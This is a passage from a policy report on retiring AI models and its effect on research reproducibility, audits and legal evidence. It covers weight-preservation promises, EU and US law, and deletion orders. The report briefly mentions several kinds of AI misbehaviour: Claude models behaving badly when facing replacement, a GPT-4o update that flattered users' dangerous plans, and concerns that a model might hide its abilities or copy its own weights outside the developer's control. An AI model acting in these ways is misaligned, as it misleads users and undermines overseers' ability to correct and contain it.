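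The largest discrepancy was in a study that used GPT-4 to translate programs between programming languages. The published success rate for programs written in Python was 79.9%, but Angermeir and colleagues got between 46% and 55% with the June 2023 snapshot. The paper did not specify a snapshot, so the original researchers may have used a different one, or the gap may have another cause. Comparing the March and June snapshots might have shown whether the choice of snapshot explained the gap, but OpenAI has now shut down both.

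### Changes that nobody announces

A developer can also replace a model but keep its name. In OpenAI's API, "gpt-4-turbo" is a label that points to a dated snapshot. If a company points such a label to a new snapshot, customers who use it get a different model without changing their own software. Labels can also make it unclear which models are being retired. OpenAI's email about the October shutdowns listed "gpt-4-turbo" but not the snapshot behind it, and one customer complained on the company's forum that people had to guess whether both would be shut down.

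Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated snapshot. OpenAI promises not to make changes that affect a snapshot's output, but Angermeir and colleagues could not test that promise because so few of the studies had specified a snapshot. Chen and colleagues did not test it either, because the March and June versions of GPT-4 they compared were separate snapshots.

Researchers and auditors have more difficulty knowing which model is answering when their requests go through another company. Dong and colleagues warn that a cloud platform or reseller may use a different version or different default settings, or even supply a different model from the one it advertises. Sarkar notes that if a host changed a model during his tests, the change would look from outside like ordinary variation between runs.

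Products without published versions, which account for about 10% of the mentions that Wolfrath and colleagues found, are even harder to trace. If a company replaces such a product's model a week after an accident, an investigator may never learn that the original is gone. The percentages above would not include the change, because no retirement date would record it.

### A checklist for recording model use

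Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that researchers would complete for every model they use. Researchers would record the exact snapshot, the model's role in the study, the date of use, the prompts, the settings and the number of runs. If they ran the model on their own machines, they would also record the chips, the software and the exact copy of the weights.

Under Dong and colleagues' checklist, researchers using models on somebody else's servers would record the platform, how much they spent, whether the developer had announced a retirement date, and what readers could do once the model had gone. Dong and colleagues compared it with four existing checklists and found nothing in those about retirement dates or plans for what happens afterwards.

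Researchers could publish the model's raw answers, or name an open-weight substitute and report how it performed. If they did neither, they would have to state that the study could not be repeated exactly. In a made-up example, a study sends 45,000 requests to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o to classify opinions in political discussions, at a cost of $11.25. The completed form gives the model's shutdown date, 23 October 2026, and says all the model's answers are available with the code.

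This would take researchers very little effort, and with it Angermeir and colleagues would not have had to guess which version of GPT-4 to use. However, the checklist cannot keep a model available, and a researcher can complete it by stating that nobody will be able to repeat the work. The checklist also covers only research, so an employer that sorts job applications with a chatbot would have no reason to complete it, even though an auditor would need the same information.

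### What an investigator needs from an old snapshot

None of the four studies describes an accident inquiry, lawsuit or regulator's investigation that failed because a developer had retired a model. The argument for keeping old models for audits therefore rests mainly on what an investigator would need to find out.

Suppose a chatbot tells someone with a heart condition to stop taking a medicine. A saved copy of the conversation shows what it said, but an investigator would also want to know how often the model gave such advice and what prompted it. Because the answers vary, an investigator with the original snapshot could submit the same conversation 300 times, then remove one detail at a time to see which ones affect how often the advice appears.

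If 60 of the 300 answers contain the dangerous advice, the fault is common enough that ordinary testing should have found it. If none do, the investigator can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, because a model that gave the advice 1% of the time would have only a 5% chance of never giving it in 300 runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The company that ran the chatbot might want this evidence as much as the patient does.

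Both sides in a lawsuit might want to run the snapshot. In the earlier job-application example, the employer might want to run it as much as the rejected applicant does, because it could show that a different name would have made no difference. If neither can run the model, the outcome may depend on who has the burden of proof.

Court cases are also slow compared with the life of a model. In England, people generally have six years to sue for breach of contract. GPT-5.1 has a snapshot dated November 2025, and OpenAI plans to shut it down on 1 April 2027, less than 17 months later. OpenAI says it removed the model from ChatGPT even sooner, on 11 March 2026. An investigator could still have used a chat version of GPT-5.1 in the API for a few months after that, and this version was presumably closer to what ChatGPT users had seen, but OpenAI scheduled it to shut down on 23 July.

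Auditors may also need an old snapshot to run a test that did not exist when the model was in use. Suppose researchers develop a test in 2027 and find that several models give worse medical advice to people who make spelling mistakes. A hospital that used an earlier model in 2025 would need to know whether its patients had been affected. If it could run the test on each snapshot it had used, it could find when the problem began and ended, and review only the cases from those months. Testing its current model would not answer the question, because the developer might have introduced or fixed the problem since.

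In the closest real example in these studies, Sarkar's requests to a DeepSeek model failed, and the host retired the model before he could find the cause. To see whether his software's 60-second limit could have caused the failures, he tested 11 models that were still available. One took almost 78 seconds to answer, so the software would have recorded it as a failure. This made the time limit a plausible explanation but could not confirm it for the DeepSeek model. The consequences were minor, but an investigator with only newer models to test after a serious accident would face the same difficulty.

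### Whether old models still matter after they are replaced

Researchers are moving on from old models faster. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, analysed 108,514 papers that cited 62 language models, and separated those that had used a model from those that only mentioned it. She defined a model's lifespan as the time its yearly use stayed above half its peak. The average lifespan was 23% shorter with each later year of release. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of those released in 2023 peaked after a year and a half.

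The true decline may be somewhat smaller. Trišović had data only to the end of 2025, and she left out models whose use was still growing. The newest models in her sample are therefore probably ones that peaked early. However, she found the same pattern when she changed the minimum age of the models she included.

These results suggest that few people will want an old model for new research, which weakens the case for keeping every model open to the public. But people may still need one to check old results, since a doctor may rely on a 2024 paper about GPT-4 after researchers have stopped using the model. Faster replacement also means that more papers will depend on models that are no longer available, and Trišović herself warns that this harms reproducibility.

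Angermeir and colleagues rejected the argument that each new model is at least as good as the last at everything. If it were, old results might matter less, because a study from 2023 would show the minimum that current models can do. They rejected the argument because their results for program translation and for summaries of Python and PHP code were worse than the published ones. They did not know exactly which snapshots the original researchers had used, so this is weak evidence that newer versions were worse, but it is a good reason not to assume that they were better.

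Whether a newer model is better makes little difference to an audit. If a model wrongly rejected a job applicant in 2025, even a replacement that treats everyone fairly would not undo that rejection.

Most old experiments will probably never be repeated, and many do not need to be. A paper that ranked the chatbots available in 2023 is now mainly of historical interest. A developer could reasonably store its old models and run them only when somebody has a specific question. This might not cost the person asking much, since Angermeir and colleagues spent about $30 to $450 on each study they repeated.

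### What saved answers can and cannot settle

Keeping a model's answers costs less than keeping the model, and it can be enough to expose serious mistakes. Sarkar found several in his own study by re-reading the answers he had saved. The models had to label the rules they had copied directly from a text, and almost one in five of the rules labelled this way did not match any rule marked in the text. He also found that combining his test runs in another reasonable way changed the results for four of the eight models. He could check this after half of the models were no longer available, and he notes that summary figures alone would not have been enough.

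But somebody has to save and share the answers. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's developer forum asked for old answers, logs and test results from the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had shut down two years earlier. Nobody had replied by mid-November.

Even a complete set of logs covers only the questions people asked. Suppose a customer writes to her energy supplier's chatbot in 2025, in imperfect English, and asks to pay a £600 bill in instalments. The chatbot tells her she must pay it all at once. A year later, she complains that the chatbot would have offered instalments to someone who wrote fluently.

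If the supplier kept a full log, the log will show the customer's message, the chatbot's answer, the date and perhaps the model snapshot used. An investigator can compare the answer with the supplier's rules. If those rules allowed instalments for any bill over £500, the chatbot was wrong, and the customer may not need further evidence to get the decision changed.

The log cannot show what the chatbot would have told a fluent writer with the same bill. The supplier may have thousands of other conversations on file, and these might show that fluent writers got instalments more often. But it would be hard to tell how much of the difference was due to their English, because those customers also had different bills and payment histories, and asked in different ways.

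With the snapshot and the supplier's original instructions, the investigator could correct the English in the customer's message, change nothing else, and submit each version 500 times. Suppose the chatbot refuses instalments in 60% of answers to the original message and 40% of answers to the corrected one. The standard error of the difference is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 500), or about 3 percentage points, so a 20-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The customer would then have good evidence that her English affected the answer.

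## What AI developers keep, by promise and by law

An investigator can rerun the energy supplier's chatbot only if somebody has kept the model and the supplier's instructions. Anthropic appears to be the only large developer of server-only models that has publicly promised to keep its weights. Laws in the EU and the United States require developers to keep certain documents, logs and test results, but none of the main AI laws requires them to keep a retired model in working order.

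### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of any model it puts to "significant internal use" from then on. It promised to keep them for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Including internal models is useful because an accident could involve a model that outsiders never saw. The promise does not cover internal models that Anthropic had already stopped using.

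Anthropic retires models because of the growing cost of serving them, but it acknowledges several drawbacks. Users lose models they value, and researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones. In tests, some Claude models also behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no other way to object. Anthropic's most speculative concern is that models might have morally relevant preferences about being replaced. Its list of drawbacks does not mention audits, accident inquiries or court cases, which may explain why the promise leaves out much of what an auditor would need.

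The largest omission from Anthropic's promise is outside access. Anthropic wants to be able to make old models available again, but nobody else can require it to. The promise also covers only the weights and a report on each model, and does not mention the serving stack. Anthropic presumably keeps the tokenizers, since the weights would be little use without them, but old system prompts and default settings are easier to lose. An archive of weights would not have preserved any of the causes of Claude Code's decline in spring 2026.

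The promise also lasts only as long as the company. If Anthropic became insolvent, whoever managed the insolvency would normally try to sell its assets to repay creditors, and the weights would be among the most valuable. It is unclear whether a buyer would have to keep the old weights, or whether the company's "lifetime" would continue after a merger. Even while Anthropic is solvent, outsiders cannot check that the files exist, and Anthropic could withdraw the promise.

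The report on each model includes an interview in which Anthropic asks the model about its development and use, and records any preferences it expresses about future models. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

These interviews would not help an auditor much. A model does not remember its conversations with customers, and Anthropic accepts that its answers can depend on the context of the interview. Anthropic's analysis of how people used the model could be more useful, but the company has promised only to preserve that analysis, not to publish it.

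### Claude Opus 3 after its retirement

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it running. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of its chat service can still use the model, and anyone else can apply for API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter because it had asked in its interview for somewhere to share its "musings and reflections". Anthropic reviews the model's essays before posting them but does not edit them.

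This is better access than outsiders have to most retired models. Anyone with a subscription can ask Opus 3 a new question and see whether it still makes an old mistake. But the chat service adds its own instructions, so repeating an experiment that originally used the API would require API access. Anthropic would have to approve that, which could be awkward for someone investigating the company.

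Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because staff and users were fond of its character and partly because it is interesting to study. A choice based on the needs of published research might have been different. In the biomedical abstracts that Wolfrath and colleagues searched, 70 papers used Opus 3, but more than twice as many used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had retired in October 2025. An auditor may well need an unpopular model, perhaps one that gave bad advice.

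Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models, though it hopes eventually to preserve models in a way that works on a larger scale.

### Whether OpenAI's planned shutdowns took place

OpenAI promises six months' notice only for generally available models in its API. Customers get at least three months for a specialised version or an image model, but may get only two weeks for a preview. GPT-4.1 is due to shut down in January 2027 after the same shortened notice as GPT-4o. At least one poster on OpenAI's developer forum has complained that the company did not give the required notice.

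ChatGPT users often get less notice. OpenAI gave them 15 days for GPT-4o and, in May 2026, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 days for o3, one of its reasoning models.

The shutdowns of 23 October 2026 went ahead, as Batista reported. The website endoflife.date, where volunteers track when products lose support, lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini and o4-mini among the other models shut down that day. OpenAI's list for October also included the earliest GPT-4o snapshot, from May 2024.

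OpenAI had scheduled two more rounds of shutdowns for December. Three image models were due to shut down on 1 December, a date both OpenAI and the tracker still listed in the second half of November. The shutdown probably happened, but neither list is recent enough to confirm it. GPT-5, its smaller and "pro" versions, o3 and o3-pro are due to follow on 11 December, which was still six days away on 5 December. If OpenAI keeps to that date, GPT-5 will have been available for 16 months.

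### Whether OpenAI keeps the weights

OpenAI's deprecation policy covers when customers will lose access to a model but not what happens to its weights. OpenAI offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which implies that it keeps at least some weights for a time. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to publish a policy on retired weights and to document each major model's behaviour and known limitations before retiring it.

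量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how admirers of GPT-4o have campaigned for the same thing, with demands that have become more modest over time. By 11 October 2026, a petition to keep the model in ChatGPT and the API had 23,930 signatures, while another asking OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research had 472. Most supporters evidently wanted to keep talking to GPT-4o rather than study it.

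In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to publish the weights of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under a licence that would let anyone use and modify them. The coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o as low-risk for cyberattacks, biological threats and autonomous action. Failing publication, it asked OpenAI to promise not to delete the weights. A promise to keep one set of weights would cost very little. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not responded, which does not mean that it has deleted anything.

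In August 2025 OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025), but these were new models rather than retired ones.

A promise to keep "GPT-4o" would also need to specify which versions it covered. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the model in ChatGPT, and it began to praise almost anything users told it, including clearly dangerous plans. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Someone investigating advice the model gave that week would need the version running then, and the March 2025 weights would be a poor substitute.

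The question matters in practice because families began suing OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o emotionally manipulated users during long conversations. The lawsuits give OpenAI a strong reason to keep the weights for now, since American courts can penalise a party that destroys relevant evidence.

### Old names that lead to new models

Google and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, may send requests for a retired model to a newer one, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic return an error.

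According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026, and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash go to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* explains that requests for the eight models retired that day go to Grok 4.3, so customers do not have to change their software.

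Redirection is convenient for a business that wants its software to keep working. For a researcher re-running an old script, it is worse than an error, because they may get plausible answers from the wrong model without noticing. One of the names xAI redirects, "grok-4-0709", identifies a snapshot by its date, so even someone who followed the usual advice to record the exact snapshot could get answers from a different model.

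Something similar can happen before a model is retired. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o noticed that another model was answering when they discussed emotional or sensitive subjects. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said this was a safety measure. An auditor reading an old conversation would therefore need a record of both the model the user chose and the model that answered.

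Google sometimes gives customers little notice. It announced on 1 December that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to another model from 15 December. It announced the redirection for Gemini 2.5 Pro 29 days ahead, but had previously given a shutdown date in October. Customers who read the documentation therefore had a longer warning. xAI gave customers about nine days' notice.

People who have never used a model may lose access to it before existing customers do. Google Cloud, Google's service for businesses, blocks new access to a model one month before retiring it. In October or earlier, a user of Google's separate developer service complained in *Gemini-2.5-pro returns "no longer available to new users"* that a new project could not use Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its published shutdown date had not arrived. This is a particular problem for auditors, who may first need a model when somebody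 complains about it.

Some business customers may be able to keep an old model for longer. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a customer reports that Google said Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter "Extended Lifecycle Access" in October 2026. The customer was unsure whether this would cover the Canadian servers their application used.

Google Cloud describes retired models as "permanently deactivated", which rules out ordinary use but leaves unclear whether Google deletes the weights. Neither Google nor xAI appears to have publicly promised to keep the weights of retired models. xAI has published the weights of some older models, including Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. But Wolfrath and colleagues still classed Grok 3 as a commercial model in July 2026, two months after xAI retired it.

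### Meta's published weights

Meta's Llama models are open-weight, so access to them does not depend on a promise of this kind. Wolfrath and colleagues found 133 papers that had used Llama 2, which researchers with suitable chips can still run.

This protection covers only the models Meta chooses to publish. It is also not enough for a full audit of Meta's own chatbot, because a Llama download does not include the instructions and filters Meta used with the model. Meta appears to have made no public promise to keep those instructions and filters.

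### Documents and access under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as GPT-5, and high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications.

Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must describe how the developer trained and tested the model, and give the evaluation results. The developer must provide it on request to a national authority or the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI. Under Article 54, a developer based outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there, who keeps a copy for ten years after the model goes on the market.

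These duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. That is too late for the 2023 versions of GPT-4, which OpenAI has already shut down. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began, so it was covered immediately. Ten years from its release is August 2035, more than eight years after its planned shutdown. For most of those ten years, officials could read how GPT-5 performed in OpenAI's tests but might have no way to run a new test.

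Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model directly under Article 92 if the documents are not enough to assess whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through the API or by other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

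Article 92 does not exclude retired models, so the Commission could reasonably ask a developer to reload weights that it still has. But the Act does not require the developer to keep them. A developer that had deleted the weights before the Commission asked could argue that compliance was impossible, as a shop could if it had no control boards for a repair. The Commission can impose the fine only for intentional or negligent conduct, and it might struggle to prove either if the deletion was lawful at the time.

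Only the Commission can use Article 92, not a rejected job applicant or a university researcher. An individual complaint would rarely involve a risk across the EU.

### High-risk systems and the six-month log

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are closer to what the job applicant needs. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must keep the system's technical documentation for ten years. The provider and the employer that uses the system must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

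Six months is short for this purpose. If an employer in the EU rejected someone in January and deleted the log in August, the log would be gone before a complaint the following year. Even if the employer had kept it, the log might not have been enough, because the Act requires it to record events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but generally not the full application and the model's full answer.

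Article 77 allows public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, to ask for a high-risk system's documentation. If the documentation does not settle whether discrimination has occurred, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system. An equality body could use these tests to find out whether changing an applicant's name changes the result. This is the Act's most useful power for the applicant's case, but it has the same weakness as Article 92, because nobody has to keep the old system testable.

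The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for uses such as recruitment, to give companies and standards bodies more time to prepare.

### The EU code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

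Developers that signed the transparency chapter must keep their model documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. When they update a model, they must also keep the earlier documentation. These records could help an investigator work out which version of the model was in use on a particular date and how it differed from the next. Under the safety chapter, developers must keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years.

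The safety chapter also includes a commitment for developers of the most advanced models to give independent evaluators free access. That access is for finding risks in the most capable versions on the market, so a developer could meet the commitment without reopening access to a retired model.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. They can remove trade secrets and other sensitive details from the published versions, but must keep what they remove for five years. The Act does not give outside auditors a right to see the removed information, and it does not require developers to keep conversation logs or a working copy of the model.

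New York went further in the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. According to Jones Walker, a law firm, developers had to keep records of their safety tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) adds that developers had to keep documentation of their safety protocols for five years and give the state's attorney general and homeland security division unredacted access to it. They also had to commission an annual audit of those protocols and keep the auditor's report for the life of the model plus five years.

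Even this version would have preserved only part of what an auditor needs. Suppose a developer tested whether a model would help someone attack a power station, and kept the 2,000 prompts, the settings and the marking scheme. After the model's retirement, an outsider could run the same test on other models. But an outsider who suspected that the developer had marked the original answers too generously might be able to re-mark them only if the developer had kept them too. Nobody could check whether slightly different prompts would have produced worse answers.

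New York's RAISE Act probably no longer requires developers to keep repeatable test records. Hochul signed the Act on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the final version became law on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amendment as a substantial overhaul that brought the Act close to California's, which has no such requirement. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, which could be true even if the record-keeping duty was removed. Accounts that set out the duty in detail, such as JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, appear to describe the earlier text.

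The final Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, retains one provision that could help investigators. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. If a company gives only nine days' notice of a retirement, as xAI did, a report made within 72 hours could reach officials while the model is still running, but one made after 15 days might not.

### The position in the UK

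The UK has no general AI statute and no equivalent of the EU's documentation duties. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with developers, but has no statutory power to demand a retired one. The Information Commissioner can demand information about how an organisation uses personal data and can inspect its systems. These powers could reveal much about an automated decision, but data protection law does not require the organisation or its supplier to keep an old model.

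Court rules in England and Wales offer a limited form of preservation. Once someone is contemplating a civil claim, lawyers must tell their clients to preserve documents they may have to disclose, including electronic files they would otherwise delete. The rules define a document as anything that records information, which certainly covers a model's system prompt and arguably covers its weights.

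This duty comes too late if the developer has already deleted the files. It also applies only to the parties to the claim, and the developer often isn't one. If a rejected applicant sues the employer, the employer must preserve its own records, but it probably never had the model's weights. The applicant could ask the court to order the developer to disclose documents, but the court would have to decide whether that was necessary, and an order might be hard to enforce if the developer was abroad.

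In May 2025, a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep all of ChatGPT's outputs, including conversations that users wanted to delete. The preservation order did not cover the models that produced those outputs. OpenAI challenged the order and lost again in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). The continuing obligation ended that autumn.

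### The White House accord

In September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI's owner SpaceX, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

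None of these announced steps specifically concerns retired models. An auditor with a broad remit could ask what a company does with old weights and recommend keeping them. But the auditor would work for the company, and hiring one does not oblige the company to keep a model or let an injured person's expert examine it.

### Who must keep what

The table covers both voluntary promises and legal duties. Among the server-only developers, only Anthropic has an entry that includes weights.

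| Source | What they must keep | For how long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment (voluntary) | Weights of released models and of models in significant internal use since November 2025, with a report on each | At least as long as the company exists | Whoever Anthropic allows |
| OpenAI, Google and xAI | No public promise to keep retired weights | None stated | Nobody has a right to access |
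| Meta's Llama models | No promise needed for weights already published | As long as anyone keeps a copy | Anyone with a copy |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, including test results | Ten years after release, for representatives of non-EU developers | AI Office and national authorities |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical documentation and automatic logs | Ten years for documentation, normally at least six months for logs | National authorities; equality and similar bodies can request documentation |
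| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Model documentation, including earlier versions, and records of serious incidents | Ten years after release for documentation, at least five years for incident records | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Information removed from published safety documents | Five years | No right of access for outside auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Probably much the same as in California | Probably the same as in California | State regulators, with no known right for outside auditors |
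| Court rules in England and Wales | Documents relevant to a claim, possibly including weights | From when a claim is in prospect until it ends | The parties, if the court's disclosure rules allow |
| White House accord (voluntary) | No announced duty to keep retired models | None stated | Auditors that the companies hire, within their terms |

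## When old weights should or must be deleted

An auditor would like developers to keep every retired model, but keeping some of them could be dangerous and keeping others could be illegal.

### Models too dangerous to keep

In *On model weight preservation*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic should not have promised to keep its models' weights, though he accepts that there is a considerable case for the promise. Developers test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Häggström considers these tests unreliable, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do. He also points out that people often keep finding new abilities for months after release.

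Häggström imagines that a Claude model has been in use for some time when somebody discovers that it is extremely good at, for example, designing biological weapons. Anthropic would have to shut it down quickly. If Anthropic kept the weights, a thief could steal them, or the model or a related one could copy them to a computer outside Anthropic's control. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights in that situation, and that the situation is plausible enough to make the promise a mistake.

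This is a good objection to an unconditional promise, but Anthropic could answer it by adding an exception for dangerous models. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the ethics of the promise, finds the objection fairly compelling and considers a promise with safety exceptions more credible than an absolute one. The exception would need an outside check, because otherwise a developer sued over a model could call the model dangerous and delete the evidence.

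Safety researchers particularly need to study dangerous models. One of Häggström's readers suggested moving such a model to an "airgapped" facility, with no connection to outside networks. Researchers could examine it there for a while, perhaps with a fixed date for permanent deletion. This would preserve the evidence while people are most likely to need it, but some risk would remain. If the model could help someone cause a pandemic, the harm from a single theft would outweigh anything researchers learned, and immediate deletion might be better. Deleting an open-weight model would achieve very little, because other people already have copies.

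### Theft from storage and from a running server

A developer has to protect every copy of a model's weights for as long as it keeps them. How hard this is depends mostly on whether the model is running. To steal weights stored on encrypted disks with no network connection, a thief needs both the disks and the key, which the developer can store separately. A running model is more exposed because its server receives requests from outside and normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Retiring a model therefore makes its weights harder to steal, provided the developer takes them offline.

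An audit temporarily puts the weights back on a running machine, where they could be stolen over the network, but the developer can reduce that risk by limiting how much data the machine sends out. A thief could copy 1,000 gigabytes of weights in a little over two hours over a connection that carries one gigabit a second. If the machine could send out only 100 megabytes a day, copying them would take more than 27 years. The auditor could still receive 5,000 answers of 4,000 characters each in one day, since they total about 20 megabytes. The limit would not stop an employee from stealing the disks.

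Few criminals would steal an old model if they could download a more capable one for free. The risk is greater if the old model has an unusual ability, such as finding flaws in software. A thief could run it without the developer's filters and retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Developers should guard each model according to what it can do, but the risk of theft alone is a poor reason to delete every old model.

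### Deletion orders from the US Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, has ordered several companies to delete models they trained on data they had obtained or used unlawfully. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users. The FTC reasons that a company should not profit from a model built on such data. Deleting only the data would leave the company with the model, which might also reveal data it was trained on. For example, researchers have extracted more than 10,000 word-for-word pieces of training data from ChatGPT.

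The orders are broad, but it is often unclear how much companies deleted. Cambridge Analytica had 10 days to delete any algorithms derived from the Facebook data, but it had already gone out of business, so the order's effect was unclear, as Firstpost reported. Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had 90 days to delete face-recognition models trained on its users' photos. The company, renamed Paravision, confirmed to the FTC in January 2022 that it had done so, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to delete any models it had developed with data improperly collected from children through its Kurbo app. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) suggests that models were not the real issue in that case, so there may have been none to delete.

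The FTC has sometimes been more lenient. In 2023, it required the camera company Ring to delete models unless deletion was "technically infeasible". This condition resembles the impossibility exception, but it excuses a company from destroying something rather than from repairing it. That year, the FTC also let Amazon keep voice-recognition models it had trained on children's Alexa recordings. The order only barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to build or improve models in future.

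In April 2026, Clarifai deleted face-recognition models trained on OkCupid users' photos, even though the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai received the photos from the dating site in 2014, without users' knowledge, and deleted them along with the models after the FTC settled with OkCupid.

Deletion orders may become rarer. In March 2026, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that such remedies "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*).

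Wilf-Townsend's main criticism is that deletion orders can be grossly disproportionate. They typically cover any model trained "in whole or in part" on the unlawful data, so a company could have to delete a valuable model because of a few photos among billions. He argues that courts should consider how blameworthy the company was, how much deletion would hurt each side and the public, and whether a milder remedy would be enough. Under that approach, a court could also consider that somebody may need the model as evidence.

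### How deletion can destroy evidence

Once a deletion deadline like Everalbum's has passed, preserving the model is legally impossible, even if the company has promised to keep it and has plenty of storage. Preservation also becomes factually impossible once the company deletes the last copy.

A model that a regulator orders a company to delete may be the best evidence of what the company did wrong. The FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a biased face-recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals. Its 2024 order required Rite Aid to delete customers' photos and videos and any models derived from them. A customer whom staff had wrongly treated as a thief might want an expert to test how often the system made that mistake with similar faces, but the expert could not do this once the models were deleted.

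Some FTC deletion orders make exceptions for evidence. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum let the company keep a model if a government agency asked for it, or if a law, a court order or the rules on evidence in pending litigation required it. Everalbum had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why, and confirm the model's deletion within 30 days after the obligation to keep it ended. The FTC's *Final Order* against Cambridge Analytica has a similar exception. It also gave the company extra time to delete any material that the UK's Information Commissioner was holding, until the regulator returned it.

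These exceptions would probably cover a model that legislation required the company to keep, but they would not cover one kept only under a voluntary promise like Anthropic's. They also would not help a Rite Aid customer who had not yet sued or persuaded an agency to ask for the models.

### Copyright suits

In copyright cases, a US court can order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of articles that can be used to make unlawful copies. The New York Times has asked for the destruction of all OpenAI's GPT models and other language models that incorporate its work. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 the publishers suing OpenAI were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, a decision without a full trial.

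Two cases against Anthropic have left its models intact. In the first, a judge found in 2025 that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay about $3,000 per book. The remedy requires Anthropic to destroy its stored copies of the books but not its models, according to NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog.

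In the second case, music publishers asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial. The judge refused in March 2025, partly because the request was too vague (Li, *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*). The publishers had not asked Anthropic to retrain its existing models.

If The New York Times won an order to destroy OpenAI's models, other people could lose evidence, including the families suing OpenAI over GPT-4o's conversations with users, who might need the same model the newspaper wants destroyed. The news organisations also have an interest in preserving evidence. In July 2026, they asked the judge to penalise OpenAI for allegedly deleting ChatGPT logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*.

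### Personal data inside a model

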